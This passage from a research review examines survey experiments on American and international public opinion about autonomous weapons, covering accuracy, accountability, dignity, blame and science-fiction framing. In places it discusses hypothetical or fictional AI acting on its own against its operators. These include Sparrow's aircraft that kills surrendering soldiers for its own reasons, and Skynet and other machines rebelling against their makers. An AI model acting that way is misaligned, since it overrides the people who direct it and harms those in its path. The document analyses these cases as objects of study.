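Allison and colleagues conclude that casualties mattered most. Respondents agreed, with 71% calling the number of deaths very important and 58% saying the same of the type of weapon. But the type of weapon may have affected approval more, since ratings fell further when a nuclear weapon replaced a conventional one than when deaths rose from "some" to "a massive amount". This comparison depends on how many deaths people took those words to mean, but the name of the weapon clearly had a large effect of its own. The approval ratings also showed a small preference for cyber weapons over conventional ones, which could be due to chance.

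Respondents chose nuclear weapons less often than in the 2013 experiment. When a nuclear strike was likely to succeed and a non-nuclear one had only moderate odds, they chose the non-nuclear strike 76% of the time. One reason may be that China and Russia could retaliate with nuclear weapons, while al-Qaeda, the target in 2013, could not. Another may be that respondents had more alternatives.

Autonomous weapons were not among the six types, and Allison and colleagues leave them to future research, but the table still helps in interpreting Horowitz's results. Raising the chance of success by 30 points offset about three-quarters of the aversion to cluster munitions, but only a fifth of the aversion to nuclear weapons. If the aversion to autonomous weapons is more like the aversion to cluster munitions, a modest advantage in battle would overcome most of it. Horowitz's results are only weak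 evidence that it is, because he asked about development and did not mention deaths.

Countries can agree to ban a weapon even if Americans are only weakly averse to it. More than two-thirds of the respondents strongly supported a ban on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, while fewer than a third strongly supported one on cluster munitions. Most governments have still joined a treaty banning cluster munitions, although the United States has not.

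### When rivals build the weapons

Several American surveys have found that support for autonomous weapons grows when people think of other countries having them. *Adopting AI* (2023) cites a 2018 poll by Darrell West in which 30% supported developing AI for warfare, and 45% did if adversaries were developing it. A 2025 Gallup poll found a similar rise of 14 points, and according to Axios the share who strongly supported the weapons roughly doubled, to 25%. *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*, by Vigers and Lall, reports that opposition fell to 32%, so some Americans still had moral qualms about building the weapons even if other countries had built them first.

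Gallup seems to have put both questions to the same people, which encourages them to reconsider. DiGiuseppe and colleagues (2025), in *AI on the Battlefield?*, ran an experiment in a survey of 2,500 Americans. Respondents became more supportive of lethal autonomous weapons when they learned that either rivals or allies were already developing them. The researchers take this as evidence that security concerns can override opposition to a taboo weapon. The result for allies only partly fits that explanation, because British or French autonomous weapons don't threaten Americans. People may also conclude that a weapon is normal, or inevitable, once any other country has it.

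The identity of the enemy seems to matter less. The studies of nuclear weapons that preceded Horowitz's work concerned al-Qaeda, and critics have suspected that terrorist targets inflate approval. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* tested this in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China by describing the enemy as either a terrorist group or an aggressive state. The description had no significant effect on support for using the weapons. Chinese respondents were more supportive overall than those in the other three countries.

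However, DiGiuseppe and colleagues found that competition from other countries did not change support for global cooperation to limit AI on the battlefield. People can change their answers about the weapons without changing their preferences. Someone might most want a world in which nobody has autonomous weapons, and least want one in which only China has them. That person would oppose American development at first, support it on hearing that China had started, and throughout favour a treaty binding both countries. In ITIF's 2026 poll, few people wanted to deploy AI-controlled weapons, but 71% wanted research to continue so that the country could understand them and defend itself against enemies who might use them.

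There may also be an effect too small for the study to detect. If the researchers divided their sample into three equal groups, they could reliably detect only differences of about seven percentage points or more. The phrase "global cooperation" also suggests that rivals would take part, so support for it does not show whether people would accept a treaty that binds their own country but not Russia or China.

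## How error, responsibility and dignity change support

Later researchers told respondents how likely an autonomous weapon was to kill civilians by mistake, information Horowitz had left out. They also tested two other objections that might remain even if the weapons worked well: that nobody would be held responsible for the deaths, and that being killed by a machine is an indignity. All three objections could explain public opposition without science fiction, because a person can hold any of them without having been influenced by it.

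### Which objections better technology could remove

The objection about error is that an autonomous weapon will mistake civilians or surrendering soldiers for lawful targets more often than a person would. The laws of war forbid attacks on civilians and attacks that do not distinguish them from fighters, a rule called the principle of distinction. Many lawyers doubt that present machines could follow this rule where fighters dress like civilians. Automated weapons have already misidentified targets. The Patriot air defence system, for example, has mistaken friendly aircraft for enemy missiles.

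This objection is contingent because better technology could remove it. A machine does not need to protect itself, so it could hold its fire in doubtful cases where a frightened soldier might shoot. Some writers think the objection is already overstated. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) argues that critics misunderstand the principle of distinction and define autonomous weapons too broadly.

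The dignity objection would apply even to a weapon that never made a mistake. Its supporters say that killing by algorithm treats people as data points. A victim can at least hope that a soldier will look at them and decide not to fire, but cannot appeal to a program that cannot understand what a death means.

Critics reply that victims may not care who or what kills them, that soldiers often kill without reflection or mercy, and that nobody has said clearly what dignity requires. Heller (2023), in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, traces nearly every critique of autonomous weapons to the idea that they are unacceptable because they are not human, and disputes that idea. It also appears in practical arguments, such as the claim that a machine without compassion could never obey the law. If compassion matters only because it prevents unlawful killing, that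 argument is about error, and it would not apply to a sufficiently accurate machine.

Changes in law and technology could resolve some objections about responsibility but not others. Some people may worry that everyone involved would escape punishment under present law. A legislature could fix that by making someone liable regardless of fault, and better records of what the weapon did would help. Other people think it unjust to punish anyone for an act they could neither foresee nor prevent. New liability rules would not resolve that objection, and more advanced technology could strengthen it, since a weapon that learns is harder to predict.

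### The responsibility gap

The philosophical argument starts from the ordinary principle that people are to blame only for what they could control. Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, give the example of a driver whose wheel comes off. She is blameless for the damage if she drove responsibly and had the car checked regularly. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias applied this principle to machines that learn. Their behaviour changes with experience, so their makers and users have only limited control over it, and blaming the machine seems to make little sense. When such a machine does harm, there may be nobody who can justly be held responsible.

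Robert Sparrow, also a philosopher, extended the argument to war in 2007. He imagined an aircraft, directed by a sophisticated AI, that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender. It does so for its own reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, and not because it has malfunctioned or mistaken them for a threat. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge.

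Sparrow argues that nobody can be held responsible for the attack in the pilot's place. The programmer and the commanding officer could not control it, and he compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving their care. He also argues that nobody can punish the aircraft, because punishment has to make the guilty suffer and a machine cannot suffer. Drawing on just war theory, he holds that fighting justly requires someone to be responsible for the deaths of enemies, and he concludes that armies must not use such weapons.

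The usual reply is command responsibility, the rule in military law that commanders answer for crimes by their subordinates if they knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. The lawyer Michael Schmitt argues that people who program or deploy an autonomous weapon in disregard of the laws of war remain accountable, even though nobody controls it after launch. Marcus Schulzke adds that armies already share responsibility in this way, since officers and politicians limit what each soldier can do. He argues that programmers and commanders are to blame to the extent that they failed to do what was necessary to prevent the harm.

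This works well for carelessness. An officer who sends a Harpy to search a town, knowing there is a radar beside a school, has made a decision that a court can examine. It works less well for Sparrow's aircraft if the officer tested it, followed the rules and had no reason to expect a massacre. Defenders of the weapons can call the massacre a terrible accident, like the lost wheel, and point out that the law does not require a culprit for every accident. Sparrow's supporters can answer that killing prisoners on purpose is no accident, so the disagreement depends largely on whether a machine can do something on purpose. A Harpy, which matches radar signals against a list, plainly can't. The responsibility gap is therefore a weaker argument against existing weapons like the Harpy than against the ones Sparrow imagined. Other philosophers reject his final premise and doubt that a just war requires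 someone to answer for every death.

A government could also announce that commanders will answer for whatever their machines do. *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies* describes three problems the philosopher John Danaher sees with this approach. People may not think the commander deserves the punishment, the rule may hold back useful machines, and it is hard to apply when many organisations contributed. Jungherr and colleagues also cite research suggesting that people who supervise automated systems can lose track of the situation and find it harder to step in. The legally responsible officer may therefore have had little chance to prevent the mistake.

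### A choice between two drones

Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka, of Charles University in Prague, examined all three objections in *Algorithmic Aversion?*, published online in Security Studies in 2023. They recruited 999 American adults through the survey platform Prolific in June 2022. Respondents read that their country had joined a UN-mandated force fighting Boko Haram insurgents in Nigeria. Intelligence suggested that there was a training camp in a village, and the commander could attack it with either a remote-controlled drone, whose targets a human pilot would choose, or an autonomous drone, whose targets a computer program would choose without further human input. Both drones would keep the UN troops safe, but either might kill civilians by mistaking them for insurgents.

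Respondents then said which drone the commander should use, and anyone who answered "neither" had to pick one. Both drones did the same job, so people who simply approved of attacking insurgents from a safe distance had no reason to favour the autonomous one. The design therefore avoids the fault that Millar and Moon saw in Horowitz's protective scenarios.

The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five versions. The article gives the share for the version without risk figures, and the other shares follow from its odds ratios and group sizes.

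| What respondents read about the risk to civilians | People | Chose the autonomous drone |
|---|---|---|
| No figures | 216 | 7% |
| Equal risk from both drones | 202 | 14% |
| Equal risk, and officers would be held accountable | 189 | 16% |
| Remote-controlled drone modestly riskier | 188 | 62% |
| Remote-controlled drone much riskier | 204 | 67% |

A modest advantage in accuracy raised the share of people who chose the autonomous drone by 48 percentage points compared with equal risk, with a margin of error of about 8 points. The number choosing it rose from 28 of 202 people when the risks were equal to 117 of 188 when it was modestly safer, which made the odds of choosing it about ten times as high.

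People who got no figures seem to have assumed that the autonomous drone would make more mistakes. When the researchers asked them to explain their choice, most of those who preferred the remote-controlled drone gave reasons of this kind, such as that a pilot could better tell who was a civilian. The researchers also showed the version without figures to a separate sample of 300 Americans and asked them to estimate the risks. On average, they put the chance of misidentifying a target at about 55% for the autonomous drone and 37% for the remote-controlled one.

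Reading that the risks were equal raised the autonomous drone's share from 7% to 14%. This result is fragile because it compares 16 people with 28. It was no longer statistically significant when the researchers weighted the sample to resemble the American population, or when they left out people who could not recall the risk figure.

The jump to 62% is much more secure, but it probably reflects more than a corrected belief. In the sample of 300, people's odds of choosing the autonomous drone were 3.6% higher for each percentage point safer they thought it was. At that rate, closing the 18-point gap in their estimates would roughly double the odds, as happened when people read that the risks were equal. A tenfold increase would take a gap of about 66 points, but the researchers described only a modest one. People's guesses are noisy, which makes the effect of belief look weaker than it is.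 Even so, the stated figure probably also worked as a tiebreaker, because it was the only measured difference between the drones, it concerned civilian lives, and respondents had no reason to dispute it. In a public debate, a manufacturer would announce such a figure and campaigners would question it.

About a third of respondents still chose the remote-controlled drone when it was much riskier. Increasing the autonomous drone's advantage from modest to large raised the autonomous drone's share by only 5 points, which could be due to chance. Some who chose the remote-controlled drone may have objected to the autonomous one on principle, and others may not have believed the figures, but the shares alone can't be used to tell the two groups apart.

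Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka conclude that rules on autonomous weapons may be unsustainable if the weapons become more accurate than people, because the public will then support the weapons. Their experiment suggests that opposition based on error would shrink. But respondents chose a drone for one mission, and the researchers did not ask them about rules. DiGiuseppe and colleagues found that opinions of the weapons could change without any visible change in support for international limits.

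*Mind over Metal*, a later paper by the same three researchers and Anja Dahlmann, reports the four-country experiment in which the enemy's identity made no significant difference. The experiment also varied the risk of misidentifying targets. According to the summary in *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, people in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China responded similarly to information about this risk. This makes it less likely that the American result depends on something peculiar to the United States, such as two decades of news about its drone strikes.

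### Dignity and the wish for a human decision

A month after the drone experiment, the researchers questioned 836 of the same Americans about dignity. Respondents said how much they agreed that even terrorists should be treated with dignity, and that only humans should be allowed to kill other humans. They also read about a government planning to execute prisoners with an autonomous machine, and said whether this would violate the prisoners' dignity more seriously. The researchers averaged the three answers into one score.

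People with higher scores were less likely to have chosen the autonomous drone, but the link disappeared when the researchers weighted the sample. The link was also not significant among people who had read that the autonomous drone was safer. The researchers infer that many people will set aside concerns about dignity for a modest reduction in risk to civilians.

The score is a rough measure. Anyone who believes that only humans may kill humans has almost answered the question about the drones already, so part of the link comes from overlap between the questions. The statement about terrorists gives no reason to prefer either drone, since both would kill the people in the camp. Someone who cares little about insurgents could therefore score low, and someone who dislikes air strikes of any kind could score high.

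Respondents' written explanations are more informative here. Some wrote that killing "needs to be done by human hands", and others that computers have no compassion, though nobody used the word "dignity" or complained that the weapon would treat people as objects. One person thought the autonomous drone would kill more innocent people because only a human could "make the moral choice not to fire". This respondent combined two worries that philosophers separate, that the weapon will make errors and that it has no conscience.

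In another survey, the researchers asked 1,037 Americans to compare the two drones directly. While 71% saw no difference in dignity, 41% said that being killed by a computer program was less ethical than being killed by a pilot. Those who thought it less ethical were more likely to prefer the remote-controlled drone, but views on dignity did not predict which drone people preferred. Some of the public does seem to have a non-contingent objection, then, but most people would not call it "dignity". This fits the Ipsos polls, in which about two-thirds of opponents agreed that the weapons would cross a moral line.

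The researchers also tried to rank the reasons by entering eight of these comparisons into one regression. Accuracy, military effectiveness and ethics predicted people's choices, while cost, accountability and dignity did not. This ranking deserves little weight because very few people in the analysis may have chosen the autonomous drone. The analysis covered about 160 people who had read no risk figures, and if about 7% of them chose it, as in the main experiment, the results depend on roughly a dozen people.

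Campaigners concerned about dignity often warn that autonomous weapons dehumanise their targets. Lushenko (2025), in *Dehumanization and Public Support for Emerging Technologies on the Battlefield*, distinguishes two forms of dehumanisation. The animalistic form presents people as inferior creatures and provokes contempt or disgust. The mechanistic form presents them as objects or data and produces indifference. Both make killing easier to accept, so dehumanisation could raise public support for the weapons even if it is also a good reason to ban them.

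Lushenko's earlier experiments offer indirect evidence. He and his co-authors varied the skin colour, location, sex and gender role of people whom American drones targeted. Varying these details had little effect on support for the strikes, but support was highest among respondents who received none of them. Lushenko suggests that the more the public knows about a target as a person, the less willing it may be to approve of a strike. If so, most surveys on autonomous weapons probably understate people's discomfort, because they describe the targets only as "insurgents" or "enemy units".

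He and his colleagues have since run an experiment with Americans and Israelis that compares words with pictures, and a human operator with a machine. He expects pictures that make targets look like data to affect support more than words that liken them to animals. Such a result would matter because research on framing has concentrated on pictures of the weapon and paid little attention to how its victims appear.

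### Whom people blame

For *Autonomous weapons and ethical judgments* (2022), Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka had Americans read about a military strike that killed civilians, and varied how autonomous the weapon was. Respondents approved less of the strike, and thought it less ethical, when the weapon was more autonomous. But they blamed the commanders and operators equally at every level of autonomy. If they had reasoned as Sparrow does, they would have blamed humans less as the weapon became more autonomous.

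Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025), in *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, got a different result from three experiments with a representative American sample. As the machine became more autonomous, people blamed the drone's operator less for a mistake that killed civilians, and interpersonal trust fell. Their trust in the system's reliability hardly changed.

Both findings are hard to reconcile with the Prague studies. The difference over reliability may arise because the 300 people who estimated the risks of the two drones judged them side by side, which invites people to look for a difference. If each of Zwald and colleagues' respondents judged only one system, they had nothing to compare it with. The difference over blame could depend on the job each study described. An operator who only switches a drone on has done less than one who also watches the screen, and a commander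 has ordered the strike in either case.

Respondents may also have differed in whether they could blame the machine. In *Who’s to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham ran three studies with 628 people, using stories about automated driving, medicine and military decisions. People blamed whichever party had broken a rule, whether human or machine. In the third study, the more they blamed one party, the less they blamed the other. A survey with questions only about humans could therefore miss blame that people would have put on the weapon.

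Kneer and Christen turned Sparrow's thought experiment into a short story and gave it to 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany. In the story, a general sends an aircraft to attack a metal factory, but the pilot bombs surrendering soldiers instead. Half the respondents read that the pilot was an experienced human, and the other half read that it was EMEX2, an AI system that makes its own decisions. They rated the bombing about equally wrong in both versions. They were also willing to hold EMEX2 morally responsible, although Sparrow had assumed people would balk at the idea. They assigned about as much total blame to the general and EMEX2 as to the general and the human pilot.

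The study had only about 50 people per version in each country, so it could have missed sizeable national differences. Its main finding is still a problem for both sides of the philosophical debate, since neither side thinks anyone should blame the machine. Danaher uses the term "retribution gap" for situations in which people want to punish someone but nobody deserves it. People might then blame an officer who took every precaution. They might also be content to blame the weapon, which could let a careless officer or manufacturer escape blame and would give them a reason to encourage the public to see the machine as the culprit.

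Labels may affect blame more than they affect support. In separate experiments, psychologists described the machines involved in accidents as either "autonomous robots" or simply "machines". People thought the autonomous robots had more agency, and blamed them more. Carpenter's test of "lethal robots" and "robotic weapons" measured support, not blame, so it could not have detected this effect. A name that suggests a weapon has its own intentions could make its owners look less guilty even if it didn't change opposition to the weapon.

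### Why promises of accountability change few minds

In the Ipsos polls, more than half the opponents of autonomous weapons said the weapons would be unaccountable. In the drone experiment, however, a promise of accountability had no clear effect on support for the autonomous drone. One group read that military officers had a duty to minimise the risk to civilians and would be held accountable if the strike killed civilians unlawfully. The autonomous drone's share was 16% in this group and 14% in the group that read only that the risks were equal. The margin of error on that difference is about 7 points, so a small effect is possible, but *Algorithmic Aversion?* reports that a repeat with a larger sample also found no effect.

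People may endorse accountability as a reason to oppose autonomous weapons when a pollster offers it, even though it does not decide their view. When people in the group without risk figures explained their choice of drone, only 8 of 216 mentioned responsibility. In the survey of 1,037, 57% thought it would be harder to hold someone legally accountable for deaths caused by the autonomous drone, and 55% said the same of moral responsibility, but these people were no less likely to choose that drone. Carpenter's respondents did bring up accountability unprompted in 2013, but they were explaining why they opposed the weapons in general, whereas a choice between two drones directs attention to which one works better.

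People may also assume that commanders will be held responsible for the deaths. They would then learn nothing new from a promise of accountability, and would blame commanders equally whatever the weapon, as they did in the 2022 study. The 57% figure counts against this explanation but doesn't rule it out, because someone can expect a conviction to be harder to obtain and still have no doubt that the general is to blame.

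A third possibility is that people did not believe the promise, or thought it too vague to matter. The survey of 1,037 people fits this explanation, because those who read the promise saw as large a difference in accountability between the two drones as those who did not. This weakens the experiment considerably, since it cannot show the effect of changing a belief that the promise left unchanged. A more credible guarantee, such as a law that names the responsible officer or a record of actual convictions, might still raise support, but none of these experiments tested one.

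The promise was unlikely to change which drone people chose in any case, because its wording applied to the whole strike and so should have made both drones more acceptable. Asking whether to approve the autonomous strike at all might have produced a different answer. The promise also covered only unlawful killing. An officer who took every precaution but whose weapon still hit a family would probably have broken no law, and this is the kind of case where philosophers see a responsibility gap.

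Finally, people may want the person who answers for a death to be the one who decided on it. A commander who accepts punishment for a program's choice would then look like a scapegoat, which is Danaher's worry about strict command responsibility. If so, promises of punishment should raise support only a little, while giving a person the power to stop the attack should raise it a lot. This explanation fits the fall in blame that Zwald and colleagues found, as well as the views of respondents who wanted killing left to humans. Researchers could test it by asking people to choose between a Harpy whose commander is liable for every mistake and a Harop whose operator can call off the dive but faces no special penalty. People should prefer the Harpy if they want accountability after the fact.

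## How fear of runaway machines combines with the other arguments

A frightening film can leave a viewer with an objection to autonomous weapons. Whether better technology would resolve that objection depends on what goes wrong in the plot.

In *RoboCop* (1987), a company shows its executives a security robot called ED-209. The robot orders a man to drop his gun, he drops it, and the robot shoots him anyway. Someone who takes the scene as a warning about real weapons fears a malfunction, which is a contingent objection. In "A Taste of Armageddon", a 1967 episode of *Star Trek*, two planets fight their war by computer simulation, and the people whom the computers count as dead walk into chambers that kill them. The computers work as intended, so a viewer who finds this monstrous objects to killing without human judgement, and making the computers more accurate would not answer that objection.

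In *The Terminator*, Skynet turns on its makers and its androids usually hit their targets, so viewers learn to fear disobedience rather than inaccuracy. That fear, too, would lose its basis if engineers built a machine that reliably obeys. But a machine's accuracy is not evidence that it will obey, and one that could tell a soldier from a farmer in the dark would be more dangerous if it rebelled.

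If people hear that an autonomous weapon kills fewer civilians by mistake than soldiers do, their fear of malfunction should shrink, but their objection to killing without judgement should not change. Fear of rebellion should also persist, and might grow in people who take the low error rate as a sign of intelligence. Opposition learned from films would be the easiest kind to weaken with such evidence only if viewers mostly learned to fear malfunctions.

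In the drone experiment in *Algorithmic Aversion?*, most Americans chose an autonomous drone once they read that it was safer for civilians, which suggests that information about safety can overcome fear of error. It is less clear whether films cause that fear. The article cites the defence analyst Paul Scharre's view that people have two rival intuitions about autonomous machines, one of safe and precise instruments and one of "robots run amok". It suggests that popular culture feeds the fearful intuition, but the experiment did not include viewing habits. Of the respondents' comments quoted in the article, the closest to a fear of runaway machines was that a remote-controlled drone was less likely to "perform unexpected actions".

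*Adopting AI* likewise names *The Terminator* as a possible reason for low support but doesn't test the idea. Average support for autonomous weapons in that study was 2.03 in general and 2.31 in a severe scenario, so need seems to have slightly weakened whatever was keeping support low.

The risk of error cannot be the whole explanation either. Among the 300 Americans who estimated the risks for themselves, those who thought the two drones about equally risky still tended to choose the remote-controlled one. They may have had a moral objection, feared losing control of the drone, or simply preferred what they knew. These worries easily overlap. Carpenter reported in Good Authority that one opponent in her 2013 survey wrote that in combat "robots will only make decisions based on what will promote victory". This comment describes a machine that works perfectly but could still appear in a science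 fiction film.

### Moral conviction and concern about results

Horowitz returned to the subject with Sarah Maxey, a political scientist at Loyola University Chicago. *Morally opposed?* (Horowitz and Maxey, 2026) classifies people's reasoning by whether they hold their view as a moral conviction and by whether they are concerned with the weapon's inherent characteristics or its results. Horowitz and Maxey argue that how stable a person's opinion is depends on which of the four resulting kinds of reasoning it is based on.

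The distinction between contingent and non-contingent objections leaves out moral conviction, which concerns how a person holds a belief. *Genetically Engineered Foods and Moral Absolutism*, a study of German opinion, quotes the psychologists Christopher Bauman and Linda Skitka, who define it as "the subjective belief that something is *fundamentally* right or wrong". The study links conviction to moral absolutism, the view that some acts are wrong whatever their consequences, but a person can have moral conviction without being an absolutist. For example, someone may oppose an autonomous weapon because they are wholly convinced that it is wrong to use a weapon that kills more civilians than the alternative. If they learn that the autonomous weapon kills fewer, the same conviction should lead them to change sides.

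The table gives an example of each kind of reasoning and the reaction one would expect to news of a lower error rate. Both are illustrations, not survey results.

| Kind of reasoning | Example of an objection | Expected reaction to a lower error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Moral conviction about the weapon itself | No machine should decide to kill a person | Little change |
| Moral conviction about results | The weapon will kill innocent people | Large change, if the person believes the figures |
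| Other concern about the weapon itself | Armed robots are creepy | Little change, though familiarity may wear the feeling down |
| Other concern about results | The weapon will break down and waste money | Some change, if accuracy suggests reliability |

Horowitz and Maxey tested their framework in two surveys from the Cooperative Congressional Election Study, a large academic study of Americans. Moral conviction was common among respondents. Opponents differed in their reasoning, and some people's opinions depended on the weapons' results, especially whether they would protect civilians.

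That finding settles part of the disagreement between Horowitz and Carpenter about conscience. If the protection of civilians changes people's minds because they care morally about civilians, then much of the opposition is moral, as Carpenter argued, but can still change, as Horowitz argued.

Research on persuasion may explain why civilians would matter so much. *Challenging Moral Attitudes With Moral Messages* reports two studies in which a moral argument against someone's view worked better than a non-moral one if the view was based on moral concerns, and worse if it was not. If the same holds for autonomous weapons, people who oppose them on moral grounds should find "fewer children will die" more persuasive than "we will win sooner".

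The findings warrant some caution because the respondents were American and a draft of the paper circulated in May 2020, so the framework predates most of what people have since seen of drones in Ukraine. Any survey that sorts people by their reasoning also depends on them knowing their own reasons. Horowitz had doubted that they do when Carpenter relied on written explanations.

The framework helps explain why principled opposition to lethal autonomy hardly predicted overall support for military AI in the nine-country survey. Jungherr and colleagues measured only moral conviction about the weapon itself, and they say their questions are less suited to objections based on consequences. Someone who opposes autonomous weapons because they will kill the wrong people might have scored low on this measure. Those who scored high also distinguished sensibly between uses, as their principled opposition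 went with slightly more support for non-lethal uses (0.04 on a standardised scale) and slightly less for lethal ones (-0.08).

### Which opposition lasts

*Algorithmic Aversion?* concludes that campaigners may win support quickly by arguing that autonomous weapons are unpredictable and indiscriminate, but that this support could weaken as the technology improves. It recommends combining these arguments with the argument that automated killing is immoral in itself.

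Fear of error may be harder to overcome than this suggests. The same article cites psychological research showing that people forgive mistakes by humans more readily than mistakes by machines, and that seeing an algorithm err is one reason people turn against it. Respondents in the drone experiment read a percentage, but in a real war they would also see footage of a particular house and the family who lived there. Footage of one accident like ED-209's might outweigh years of good average performance, and people whom that record had won over could change their minds again.

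*The Dark Side of Moral Conviction*, a review of research in psychology and neuroscience, also links moral conviction to an unwillingness to compromise and a tendency to avoid information that challenges the belief. Participants in a survey experiment have little chance to avoid such information, because the survey shows the error rate to everyone in the relevant group. Outside the survey, a convinced opponent may never read about the error rate, or may stop reading at the manufacturer's name. Experiments therefore probably overstate how much good test results would change convinced opponents' opinions.

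A campaign's messages can also affect whether people oppose a technology on moral grounds. In *Moral Frames Are Persuasive and Moralize Attitudes*, Kodapanakkal, Brandt and colleagues (2022) showed Americans messages against crime surveillance and hiring algorithms, in three experiments with 2,151, 1,590 and 1,015 participants. Moral and non-moral messages both persuaded people, but their attitudes became more rooted in morality after moral messages and less so after non-moral ones.

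By analogy, a campaigner who warns that killer robots will malfunction might win as many supporters as one who says that machines must not decide who dies, but lose them sooner. The analogy is loose, because hiring algorithms do not kill people and attitudes to killing may be strongly moral from the start. Still, it raises a doubt about the advice to combine the two arguments, because talk of malfunctions could dilute the moral message. The experiments did not test such a mixture. They compared only moral messages with non-moral ones.

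The most durable opposition is not always the most useful for making rules. Kodapanakkal and colleagues warn that moralizing an attitude can make people less willing to compromise, and most proposed rules on autonomous weapons are compromises. The ICRC, for example, would ban those that target people and restrict the rest. Someone convinced that no machine may ever choose what to attack could see a rule that permits the Harpy far from any town as a surrender, while someone who mainly fears mistakes could readily accept it and might keep accepting it as the weapons improved.

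### Wanting the dangerous machine first

Fear of runaway machines may also increase support for military AI. The heroes of the second Terminator film survive because they have a Terminator of their own, and a viewer could conclude that people need such machines to defend against others like them. In the nine-country survey, people who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more supportive of its military use. The reason could be a security dilemma or simply salience, the sense that AI matters.

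Jungherr and colleagues' survey doesn't settle which of these explanations is right, but most of its evidence counts against the security dilemma. The link between perceived risk and support was fairly consistent across countries. If fear of rivals produced it, the link should have been noticeably stronger in Taiwan, which faces China, than in Spain. People with more confidence in international rules and institutions were also more supportive of military AI. Their support was 0.10 points higher for each point on the confidence scale, a link as large as the one with perceived risk. The researchers had predicted the reverse, because someone who reasons from insecurity should want the technology more when the rules seem to be failing. A general habit of agreeing with survey statements could account for both results.

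Comparing the risk questions offers another check. They covered job losses, loss of control over people's lives, manipulation of voters and threats to humanity's existence. A person who expects AI to take their job has no obvious reason to want an armed drone before China gets one. If agreeing that AI threatens jobs predicts support for military AI just as strongly as agreeing that it threatens humanity's existence, salience or the habit of agreeing is the better explanation.

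The best evidence for the security dilemma comes from the United States. In *AI on the Battlefield?*, news that rivals were building autonomous weapons raised support for such weapons. People who perceived more competition from other countries were also more supportive, though so were people who liked AI in general, or who favoured militarism and American dominance. The experiment varied what people heard about other countries, but not their fear of AI.

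To find out whether fear creates demand for AI weapons, researchers would have to vary both how dangerous AI seems and whether a rival is building such weapons. They could describe AI to one group as powerful and dangerous, to another as powerful and safe, and to a third not at all, and tell half of each group that a rival is building AI weapons. If the security dilemma explains the demand, the dangerous description should raise support for the weapons mainly among people told about the rival. If salience explains it, the safe description should raise support just as much, whether or not there is a rival. Researchers could also ask about a treaty that binds every country and includes inspections. People who want the weapons only because a rival might get them should welcome such a treaty, but people who merely think AI is important have no special reason to.

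### An experiment that would combine the arguments

As of late 2026, no published experiment appears to have combined science fiction framing with an argument about effectiveness or accountability. Young and Carpenter, who summarised their study in Good Authority, reminded half their respondents of films but gave none of them an argument. Horowitz and the Prague researchers varied the arguments but left out science fiction. The experiment by Lushenko and his colleagues varies how it portrays the targets, not the weapon.

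A suitable experiment could describe the same weapon to everybody, a drone that searches an area near a village for insurgents and attacks those it finds, and vary three other details independently to make eight versions. Half the respondents would first read a paragraph comparing the drone to Skynet, with a still from the film, and the other half would read one of the same length comparing it to the Harpy, with a photograph. Half would read that in tests the drone mistook civilians for fighters as often as human pilots did, and the rest that it did so half as often as they did. Half would read that a named colonel approves the search area and will face a court martial if the strike is unlawful, while the rest would read nothing about responsibility.

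Respondents would then rate the use of the drone, a treaty banning such weapons, and a rule requiring a person to approve each attack. Ratings would work better than a forced choice between two drones. When the risks were equal in the Prague experiment, only 14% chose the autonomous drone, so a film reference could have lowered its share by at most 14 points. The researchers should also ask whether people believed the error figures and the threat of a court martial, because the earlier promise of accountability had so little effect.

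If the comparison with Skynet raises opposition by making people expect malfunctions, its effect should be much smaller when the drone errs half as often as a pilot than when it errs equally often. If the comparison makes people fear rebellion or object to killing without judgement, its effect should persist at the lower error rate. The colonel might reassure people who worry that nobody will answer for the deaths. He should do little to reassure those who fear rebellion, because a machine that disobeys its makers would disobey him too.

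The number of people needed depends on which of these questions the researchers want to answer. As with Carpenter's survey, an effect must be at least 2.8 standard errors to be detected reliably. With N people in two equal groups, about half of them opposed to the drone, the standard error of the difference is 1/√N, so detecting an 8-point effect takes 1,225 people. The same 1,225 people are enough to test for an effect of that size from the framing, the error rate and the colonel, because each of these divides the whole sample in half.

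It is harder to measure whether a lower error rate changes the effect of the framing, because this is a difference between two differences, which statisticians call an interaction. Random error in four groups of N/4 people doubles the standard error to 2/√N, so the sample has to be four times as large for the same precision.

| Question, for an effect of 8 points | People needed |
|---|---|
| Does the framing change opposition on average? | 1,225 |
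| Does a lower error rate change the effect of the framing? | 4,900 |
| Does naming a commander alter that change? | 19,600 |

A sample of 4,900 would put about 610 people in each version, three times as many as in the Prague experiment. With 1,000 people, as in Young and Carpenter's study, researchers could reliably detect only interactions of about 18 points or more.

Even 4,900 people may be too few. That sample is large enough if the reference to Skynet raises opposition by 8 points when the risks are equal and not at all when the drone is safer. If the lower error rate only halved the effect, the interaction would be 4 points and the researchers would need 19,600 people. Weighting also raises the number needed, from 4,900 to about 6,600 if it reduces precision as much as it seems to have done in the 2013 YouGov poll. To test whether the effect lasts, researchers would also have to allow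 for dropouts. The Prague team reached 836 of its 999 respondents a month later, and at that rate about 5,900 people would have to start for 4,900 to finish.

The plain version is weakened by the fact that most people who read about the Harpy will have seen the Terminator films years ago. Newly written stories would partly avoid this problem, because nobody could have come across them before, and would let the researchers test each plot separately. The drone could malfunction in one story, rebel in another, and kill exactly as its makers intended in a third. With the plain version, there would be four equal groups, and the experiment would need 9,800 people to detect an 8-point interaction between any two of them and the error rate. That is slightly more people than Jungherr and colleagues surveyed in nine countries.

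## How campaigners, journalists and officials use science fiction

Researchers decide who sees references to science fiction in an experiment, but in public debate editors, campaigners and officials make that choice, each for their own reasons. An editor wants readers, a campaigner wants a treaty, and a general may only want to assure a senator that nobody is building the Terminator. Some well-known stories also describe a film changing policy by influencing the US president directly, rather than through public opinion.

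### Who brings the films into the debate

Carpenter, who ran the 2013 survey, also interviewed leading campaigners and observed key campaign events for *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016), published in Perspectives on Politics. Many scholars had claimed that popular culture influences global policy, but few had checked by observing how policy is made.

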